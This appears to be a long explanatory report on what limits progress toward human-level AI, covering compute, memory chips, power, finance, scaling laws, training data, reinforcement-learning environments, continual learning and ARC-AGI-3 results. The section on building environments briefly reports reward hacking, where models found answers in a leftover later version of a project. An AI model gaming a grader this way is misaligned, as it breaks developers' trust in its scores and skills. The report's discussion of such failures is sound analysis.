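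Outbidding other buyers helps less with memory than with logic chips, because AI data centres are on course to take about 70% of the world's working memory this year, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. In the short run, higher bids mostly raise producers' profits. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was almost nine times that of a year earlier. Such profits are a strong reason to build more plants, and some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). But several past memory booms ended in gluts, and these cycles have driven most of the producers' former competitors out of business.

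Investment has eased the shortage of chip packaging over a couple of years. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when AI chips used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that the remaining shortfall will fall from about 20% to about 10% during 2026. The memory shortage will probably take longer to end, because it requires new chip factories, which are harder to add than packaging lines.

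Finished chips have to be installed in data centres. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates build times from satellite images, permits and company statements. It normally assumes that a data centre starts working 150 days after its roof is finished, so its dates could be off by months.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site by power in November 2026 was Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. It had overtaken Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 946 MW and belongs to SpaceX, the new owner of xAI. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order is uncertain. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million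 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, its chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

A developer with more money can build at several sites at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centres under construction for Anthropic, with 1.43 GW of total capacity and about $15 billion of loans. Investors also committed $34.5 billion to buy Google chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits from those chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that investment if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee, which is repaid last. Lenders accepted some risk on Anthropic itself, so a shortage of finance probably doesn't limit the leading developers today.

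Some people in the industry disagree. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies, calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, and says meeting demand in 2030 could take nearly $7 trillion. Both views may be right, because a small cloud company can't borrow as easily as Anthropic can with Broadcom's backing.

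Electricity was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS, and it remains one for some companies. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a blog post, cites a CNAS figure of more than 2,100 GW waiting to connect to the grid. That is far more than all the world's AI chips use, but such queues include many speculative projects that nobody will build. The post also cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 will slip to 2028. Equipment is another problem. An investor newsletter, Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, mentions reports of waits of more than three years for some transformers, though this is weak evidence about the typical wait.

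Rich developers can avoid part of the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, or by paying more for a site that already has permits and a connection. Plans for the largest proposed sites include their own off-grid power plants, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

The shortages also affect one another. A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less reason to expand, and when the power arrives there aren't enough chips to use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the bottleneck alternates between power and chips.

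How soon extra spending leads to a new model depends on whether it buys existing capacity. TSMC makes a logic die about four months before the finished chip ships. Installation then takes a few weeks to three months, and training takes several months more. A developer that outbids somebody for existing capacity could therefore have a new model in about a year. If the money has to pay for a new chip factory, the wait is three to five years.

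### Will growth slow around 2030?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2025 that the inputs to AI can't keep growing at their current rate much beyond 2030. The largest technology companies can afford a $10 billion training run. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars, more than those companies earned in a year, and the one after that trillions. Todd estimated that AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales merely stayed level, so ten times as many chips would need 40%. He thought TSMC could fairly comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but that making fifty times as many would be a huge challenge. The supply of good researchers is also limited.

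Todd expected these limits to take effect between 2028 and 2032. Progress would then slow unless AI had become good enough to generate the revenue to fund its expansion or to help with AI research. He considered a slowdown about as likely as not.

A limited supply of chips may not hold developers back, because they can take compute from other users. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of what was running. Much of the rest went to tasks such as choosing which posts people see on Instagram. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year while the world's has grown threefold, so OpenAI's share has been rising.

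Developers can outgrow the chip industry only until they hold most of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. That is a fourfold gain, which training compute at its present growth rate achieves in about ten months. To keep up fourfold annual growth once developers reach this limit, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI had already started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

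More efficient methods are a better reason for optimism. According to Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, they have recently cut the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of about three each year. With compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and increases a hundredfold in 1.7 years. If growth in compute slowed to 1.5-fold a year and methods kept improving threefold, a hundredfold increase would take 3.1 years. If improvement in methods also slowed to 1.5-fold, it would take 5.7 years. That improvement may well slow too, because the most valuable advances seem to help mainly in large training runs.

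Todd is probably right that growth in compute will slow, and the shortages of 2026 suggest the slowdown could come before 2030. TSMC was already refusing its largest customers about a year after he described its capacity as comfortable. *Trends in AI* is more optimistic and says present trends appear set to continue through 2030. Even in the pessimistic version of the calculation, progress continues but takes about three times as long.

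### Scaling laws

Developers want more compute because its effect on a model's predictions is unusually regular. They measure a model's prediction error by its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A scaling law relates this loss to compute. In simplified form,

L = E + k / Cᵃ

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used in pre-training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, k and a from smaller training runs. DeepMind's 2022 estimates imply that a is about 0.15 if the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Since 100 to the power of 0.15 is about 2, a hundred times as much compute halves the avoidable part of the loss.

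Suppose the irreducible loss, E, is 1.7 and a model has a loss of 2.0. With 100 times the compute, the loss would fall to 1.85, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token would rise from 13.5% to 15.7%. That increase would cost billions of dollars, but small gains in prediction can come with large gains in ability. GPT-4 took only about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was far better at almost everything.

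No value of L corresponds to human-level work. People are worse than fairly small language models at guessing the next token, yet they can run an office. A model can also lower its loss by predicting more names and dates correctly while remaining just as likely to forget the owner's rule about invoices. The formula covers only pre-training, whereas developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore use a scaling law to predict quite accurately how much the next run will reduce the loss, but not how many more runs they need before the model can replace an accountant.

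### Does the shortage explain the absence of human-level AI?

The world already has enough chips for a much larger training run than any known so far. An H100 does about 10¹ⵐ operations a second. If 20 million of them trained one model for three months at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 120 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody could do this in practice, because the chips belong to many companies, sit in hundreds of places and are busy serving customers. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, a run of that size would come about three years after Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. Even pooling the world's chips would therefore have put developers only two or three years ahead of the present trend.

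The main effect of limited physical supply is probably to slow how fast developers can improve their systems and try out new ideas. Developers still seem to be missing something that more chips alone wouldn't provide, since some weaknesses have persisted even as models have grown much larger. For example, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 lack long-term memory storage. More compute could still turn out to be enough, as critics have often said that larger models would never do something that the next model then did. If a human-level system needs only 100 times as much compute as today's models, the shortage is the main reason nobody has built one, and the remaining delay is a matter of years.

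Supply would matter much more once somebody had built a human-level system. If such a system needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 20 million H100s running day and night could do the work of about 80 million full-time employees, while the world has more than 3 billion workers. Carlsmith's range is wide enough that the true number of employees could be a hundred times larger or smaller, but at his central estimate, the owner of the first human-level system would have far too few chips to meet demand.

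## Is there enough of the right training data?

Even with unlimited chips, a developer needs useful training data. Text isn't yet scarce enough to explain why nobody has built a human-level system. Developers have far less data on how people do their jobs, and even less on the physical experience a robot needs.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the researchers revised in 2024. They started with Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly

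250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain. When the researchers simulated the plausible ranges, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then assumed that developers could keep only 10–40% of the web after removing duplicates, because much of it is too poor to be useful. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

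The largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens at the time and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in

ln 30 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

or around 2028. The full forecast, which also considered how much compute developers would have, gave the same median year and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The original paper had expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. The date moved because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm.

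Reported training datasets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At 2.4-fold a year, datasets would have grown from 10 trillion tokens to about 58 trillion by 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3 used 36 trillion in 2025, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a little over 32 trillion for its 2026 model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The leading American developers rarely publish the figure and may be using more.

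Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock of text would be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. A shortage of text could therefore limit progress within a few years, but it is unlikely to be the main limit now.

The shortage is worse in other languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content. The same share of 510 trillion tokens would be less than 7 trillion, including low-quality text. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

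### Repeating text and generating more

Developers can make their text go further by repeating it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. More passes still helped until about the 16th, and the gains ended at 40. A common way to describe this, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, is that the value of each repetition decays exponentially:

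D = U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−r/c))]

Here U is the number of different tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, c sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and D is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. If c is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Training on the same data too many times can make a model worse, which the formula doesn't account for. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that models trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens eventually began to memorise them and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers reduced this problem by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these methods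 matched the best result of the standard approach with about a fifth of the data.

That's a large saving, but 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's dataset. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist with more data, though nobody knows whether it will at full scale. The method also uses a lot of compute, which is sensible if compute is growing much faster than text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) likewise finds that as data becomes more expensive, developers should use less of it and make more passes over it.

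Models can also write training text, called synthetic data. To train Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia used another company's model to rewrite fairly good web pages in several ways, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The Korean company Upstage included 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a dataset of 19.7 trillion, and *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says they made up as much as 64% of the data in the later phases of training.

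Rewriting a page about sales tax as questions and answers can help a model learn what is on the page, but it doesn't add anything the page left out, such as how an accountant decides which receipts look suspicious. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on model output made later output more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduced the problem.

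Developers can't entirely avoid machine-written text. Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* reports a Pew Research Center analysis that found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of web pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. This gives developers a reason to look for human text elsewhere. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* describes AI companies ordering 1,000 to a million used books at a time.

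### Finished documents and the work behind them

Most documents on the internet show the results of work but leave out many of the steps that led to them. A published contract doesn't show which clause the lawyers fought over, or why one side gave in. A company's accounts don't show that the auditor became suspicious and phoned the warehouse. People rarely write these steps down, because their colleagues already know them or because they are hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient "looks wrong" long before she can explain why.

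A model trained on finished documents can therefore learn what a good report looks like without learning how to find out what should go in it. The owner's rule about invoices over $5,000 is an extreme case because it may exist only in her head.

Software is an important exception. Programmers use tools that save every change to their code, often with a note explaining why, so a project's history contains mistakes along with their corrections. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors spend huge sums on companies' private code for this reason. AI developers are also putting more such records into pre-training. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, SK Telecom substantially increased the share of whole software projects and step-by-step records of tool use in its latest model's training data.

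Emails and chats could show how other kinds of work are done. In Perfil's *RDC*, the journalist Marcelo Molina says technology companies are buying corporate archives because they contain real discussions, conflicts and problems. But many companies will refuse to sell their clients' secrets, and an email archive leaves out what people said in person. Villalobos and colleagues think developers won't be able to use most private messages, because of privacy law and because the messages are split among different owners.

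### Making a reinforcement-learning environment

If nobody recorded the work, a developer can have the model practise it. This requires an environment, which is a simulated workplace containing the files and software the model can use. Each task in it has instructions and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, explain why good environments are hard to produce.

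Suppose a vendor wants to teach a model to pay a small firm's bills. Its engineers build copies of an accounting program and an email inbox. A bookkeeper invents a month of invoices, including a duplicate and a large one that needs the owner's approval, and then does the task herself to check that it's possible. The grader compares the model's payments with hers and gives no credit if the model paid the large invoice without approval.

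Then the vendor has to check that the model can't cheat. Cheating, known as reward hacking, was a top concern among Barber and Denain's interviewees. In some programming tasks, for example, models found the correct fix by looking at a later version of the project that the designers had forgotten to remove. If the grader rewards this, training makes the model better at looking up answers without improving its programming.

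The difficulty must also be right, because the model learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at a task. If it succeeds 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 6%, so the model learns nothing from most of the computing. This is a particular problem for long jobs, which a model may fail every time until it has mastered many of the steps.

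Most of the typical costs in the table come from Barber and Denain. The computing estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), and the price of automatic production comes from a blog post, *The Training Grounds* (2026).

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
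| One task | $200–2,000 |
| An unusually complex programming task | $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | $2,400 |
| An environment written automatically by a coding agent | $4 |

Erdil and colleagues assume that each attempt at a task produces 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so 64 attempts cost $480. They also assume that a developer uses the task in five training runs, which brings the computing cost to $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to spend that much on a task that cost $100 to make. Their company sells environments, so they benefit if developers agree, and $15 was the price xAI charged its customers, which may be well above its own costs. The general argument is still sound, because a badly graded task can waste far more money on computing than the developer saves by making the task cheaply.

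These costs are small for a leading developer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks, or more than 1,000 for each of the 867 occupations in the US government's detailed classification. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, though that figure also includes other kinds of data.

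Developers have more trouble finding and supervising people who can write good tasks. Mercor, which hires experts to train models, pays them an average of $111 an hour. Its chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. He has a reason to stress the demand, but investors seem to believe him. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the company raised that amount in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Managers must also make sure the experts don't ask a chatbot to write the tasks.

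### Why mathematics and code improved first

Mathematics needs almost none of this. A problem with a known numerical answer requires no simulated workplace, and a program can grade a million attempts with very little computation. Tests can grade code in much the same way, and code also has those unusually complete records of how programmers work. OpenAI trained o1, the first of the current "reasoning" models, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

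AI models can solve problems much sooner than the people who write them expect. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who designs problems that he's sure no model will solve for two years, then gets the answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour.

Automatic checking also makes synthetic data much more useful. A model can write a thousand solutions, and a program can discard the wrong ones before anyone trains on them. This doesn't work for tasks such as planning how to reorganise a hospital, where no program can tell which plans are wrong.

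Developers can still train models on work without a single right answer. For presentations, ChinaTalk suggests that a vendor might hire consultants and designers to write a list of criteria that the grader applies to each attempt. This probably works fairly well for slides, but a model may learn to satisfy the criteria without making a persuasive presentation. A manager's decision to hire somebody is even harder to grade, because she may not know for a year whether it was right, and no one can repeat that year dozens of times to compare different decisions.

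How much this matters depends on whether skills transfer between fields. If practice at programming also made models good at management, developers wouldn't need to simulate every job. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics tasks transfers relatively poorly to other abilities, which may be why developers are now buying so many tasks based on office work.

### Physical experience

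Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the internet's video is worth about 1,350 trillion tokens at 30 tokens per second, which implies more than 12 billion hours. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard she gripped it or the signals her brain sent to her hand. Like a finished document, it shows the robot the result but not what to do to produce it.

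Companies therefore collect data by having people steer robots by hand or use tools fitted with sensors. In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of such data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At 30 tokens a second, 270,000 hours is about 29 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek's text. If the company kept that pace for another year, it would have nearly 800,000 hours, still equivalent to less than 1% of the text.

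If each second of robot data counts as 30 tokens, which is only a rough convention, collecting as much robot data as DeepSeek has text would take about 300 million hours. At $20 an hour, wages would cost $6 billion, not counting equipment. The four largest technology companies could easily afford that. They may be holding back because nobody knows whether 300 million hours would be enough, or which tasks people should record.

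Robots have had some success in unfamiliar places. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from similar mobile robots in roughly 100 homes and added data from other robots and the web. In November 2025 it reported that a newer model had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption and assembled boxes of a kind used in a factory.

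These are familiar tasks in new surroundings, and the newer model had been trained extensively on each kind. A human-level robot would also have to handle tasks that nobody had prepared it for, such as fixing a leak under a stranger's sink. The 2025 results don't show this ability, though robots may well have improved since then. Data may not be the only obstacle, because physical skills that people find easy are often very hard for machines, as Moravec observed.

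### How much data people need

If models learned as efficiently as people, the shortage of work records would hardly matter. Someone who hears 14,000 words a day hears about 100 million by age 20. DeepSeek's model was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, which is some 260,000 times as many.

Researchers can also train a model on a human amount of language. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) trains a small model with 20 passes over 100 million tokens. Models trained on so little text can learn a good deal of grammar, but they are far from able to do office work. Even if the fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues found held at full scale, a gap of about 50,000-fold would remain.

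One objection is that people also see, hear and touch things. How much this matters depends on how one counts the data. At 30 tokens a second, 20 years of waking life amounts to about 13 billion tokens, or 1/2,500 of DeepSeek's dataset. But each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Over the same 20 years, both eyes together send about a million gigabytes, eight times as much as DeepSeek's text.

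However, counting bits is misleading because most of what the eyes send is repetitive. People born blind receive none of this data and still become lawyers and programmers. They probably learn a lot from touch and hearing, and from acting and noticing what happens, but the volume of visual data can't be what makes people efficient learners.

Evolution also gives people a head start, but the human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information, a tiny fraction of the data a large model learns from. Our ancestors also had no need for skills such as accountancy, so evolution would not have selected for them. Evolution must have contributed mainly a good way of learning and some helpful expectations about objects and other people.

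Pre-training arguably gives a model a similar head start. A developer does it once and can then copy the model a million times, so the fair comparison is how much a trained model needs to learn a new job. Models can often follow a new format after seeing three examples. But lasting improvement through reinforcement learning still takes a lot of practice, whereas a new bookkeeper can learn the owner's rule from one sentence and still follow it next year. With the figures Erdil and colleagues use, 64 attempts at one task produce 32 million tokens, equivalent to a quarter of all the words a person hears by the age of 20.

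### Wang's claim that intelligence is no longer the problem

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that the gaps keeping models from greatly surpassing people in every field are now "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" rather than intelligence. He seems to use "plumbing" to mean the connections between a model and the software and information it needs.

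Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that in December 2024 models began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Wang thinks those problems demand more intellectual ability than most people's daily work, so models must have been failing at that work for other reasons. As developers supplied the missing knowledge and context over the next two years, models got much better at programming, cybersecurity and acting on their own. He considers proving the Riemann hypothesis far harder than AI research, and concludes that models will be intelligent enough to automate all AI research.

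Wang is probably right that know-how is a large part of the gap. His view fits the early success in code, where developers had the records and the automatic tests. But he assumes that tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a model that can do the hardest tasks can also do all the easier ones. People's abilities don't follow such a scale, and models' abilities follow it even less. Almost no office temp could solve a hard AIME problem, but most would remember the invoice rule.

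Wang also has an interest in the matter. He founded Scale AI, which sells training data, and now runs Meta's effort to build superintelligence. Xataka's *El jefe de IA de Meta duda* reports that some readers dismissed the post as the story someone in his job has to tell. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to ask what evidence would show that he was wrong.

One test would be to give a model a firm's complete records, working connections to all its software and plenty of practice. If it still couldn't run the office for a month, then a lack of know-how and software access wasn't the main problem. Models did poorly when they graded philosophical arguments for METR, which is already a little evidence for that conclusion, since the task requires no company files or laboratory.

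A second test is how many example tasks a model needs to learn each new occupation. If a model that has learned law and medicine needs only a few hundred to become a good bookkeeper, Wang's account will look convincing. But if the tenth occupation takes as many as the first, the model can't learn a job the way an employee does. Wang could call that a lack of know-how too, but more bookkeeping data wouldn't teach the model to learn that way.

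## Can current methods produce the abilities that are still missing?

Most researchers agree that a model with fixed parameters won't reach human level just by getting bigger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes a "relatively broad consensus" that even current methods, which add tools and long reasoning, aren't enough. The report distinguishes evolutions of the present method, such as giving models better memory or letting them keep learning, from paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training procedures. People who argue about whether AI needs a new method often differ on which changes count as a paradigm shift.

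### Learning on the job

An employee who makes a mistake on Monday usually does better on Tuesday without anyone retraining her. Researchers call this lasting improvement from experience "continual learning." Developers can imitate it by having the harness save notes for the model to reread, or by changing the model's parameters, also called weights.

Notes work well for facts and rules. The owner's rule about invoices over $5,000 fits in one sentence, and a model that reads it before every payment will probably follow it. Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel described a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes better instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument. Nobody would learn to play that way, and Patel thinks an employer who keeps improving a model's instructions has much the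 same problem.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a model doesn't start a job as a beginner. It is more like a professional musician who forgets every rehearsal but might need only a page of notes about the band. Whether notes are enough for a given job therefore depends on how much of that job the model could already do on the first day.

Changing the weights could teach skills as well as facts, but new training can damage old skills. A model with only two weights shows why. Its output is

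output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to give 2 when both inputs are 1, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. We then train it on a second task, giving 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects the answer to the new task, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The model gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the new training pushed w₂ towards −1.

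In a large model, most weights contribute to many skills, so a month of training on one firm's invoices could make the model worse at drafting letters, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, that leads to 3 and −1. With a large model, the developer has to keep a representative sample of everything the model can already do, and pay to train on it again with each update. DeepMind researchers proposed in 2017 to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks instead, but this can limit how well the model learns the new task. If the penalty in the example is as strong as the pull of the new task, w₁ settles at 2, and the model is off by one on both tasks.

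Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for each customer. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the add-on might consist of two tables of 10,000 by 16, or 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. If it learns something harmful, the customer can delete the add-on. But an add-on that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier, and models trained this way still need far more practice than people do.

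Fixed weights also suit developers commercially. One model can serve every customer, and the developer has to test only that model before release. If a thousand copies each learned something different, the test results might not hold for any of them.

### Memory over months

The most direct way to give a model a long memory is to have it reread everything that has happened. If an office agent reads and writes a million tokens every working day, its record after a month is about 20 million tokens. A standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so processing a month's record takes about 400 times as many comparisons as processing one day's.

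Genewein and colleagues mention designs such as Mamba, whose workload grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba does this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary, so it must discard most details before anyone knows which will matter. Another option is to store the full record outside the model and retrieve the relevant parts. But when a bill arrives from a new supplier, the system has to recognize that the owner's remark three weeks ago about signatures is relevant. If she raised the limit to $8,000 last Thursday, it also has to find that message and give it priority.

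Poor handling of memory can make a model look much less able than it is. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at a set of puzzle games, and found that the testers' software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

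OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, a technique called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than the first score suggested, but both tests used the same weights, so the improvement came entirely from keeping more information available to the model.

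### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning

The games belong to a test that *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced in March. Each is a small turn-based world without instructions. The player has to explore it, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan a solution. The games don't rely on language or outside knowledge, so a model can't win by remembering something from the web.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

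The best AI system scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which preserved its private reasoning between steps and used compaction. The table gives its scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

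| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did much better on the second harness with no reasoning effort than on the first with the maximum. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so compaction may explain much of the gain, but ARC Prize didn't report the effect of each feature separately. The Next Web also warns against a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

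Astra also learned quickly. On the second harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

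These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training. A developer could make the games more familiar to a model by training it on thousands of similar ones, but Astra still had to work out the hidden rules of each game. It did this without any change to its weights, so for a short task, a good record of what has happened can substitute for continual learning.

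What Astra learns in one game doesn't help it in the next unless somebody saves its notes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can build on months of experience, as an employee does. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness. A move in a game always has the same effect, whereas the same email can please one customer and offend another. A player also sees the result of each move immediately and can usually recover from a bad one with a few extra actions. The office system that paid the $9,000 invoice, by contrast, got no sign that anything was wrong.

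### Forming new concepts

Learning the rules of a game may require only a new combination of familiar ideas, such as walls, keys and enemies, but science sometimes needs ideas that nobody has had before. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis by one of them, Alexander Lerchner, that current models face an "abstraction barrier". These models learn mainly from text, which describes the world using concepts that people have already formed, such as force and cause. Lerchner thinks a system trained this way may be able to recombine those concepts but not discover fundamentally new ones.

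The report illustrates this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Hassabis's Einstein Test is similar but easier, since a model with the knowledge of 1911 would have all three.

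The example isn't entirely fair, because no person in 1650 could have worked out general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries, many experiments and much better telescopes. A fair test would let the model request observations and build on its own results for as long as people did.

Lerchner's argument also relies on a disputed philosophical claim, that computation can't discover basic concepts without a conscious being to connect symbols with physical reality. DeepMind's AlphaZero doesn't refute this claim. It taught itself chess and Go without studying human games and found strategies that surprised experts, but its programmers had already given it the board and the rules as symbols, a step Lerchner thinks a computer can't take alone. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter either, because mathematicians can't tell whether the proof contains a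 fundamentally new idea until they fully understand it.

The barrier, if it exists, doesn't explain why AI can't yet replace an accountant, because very few jobs require inventing a concept as basic as force. Genewein and colleagues discuss it mainly as an obstacle to systems far beyond human level. They think it might keep a single system at about human level, but that large groups of such systems could still go further. New ideas about the physical world would also need experiments, and a chemical reaction takes just as long when an AI runs it.

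### Moravec's paradox

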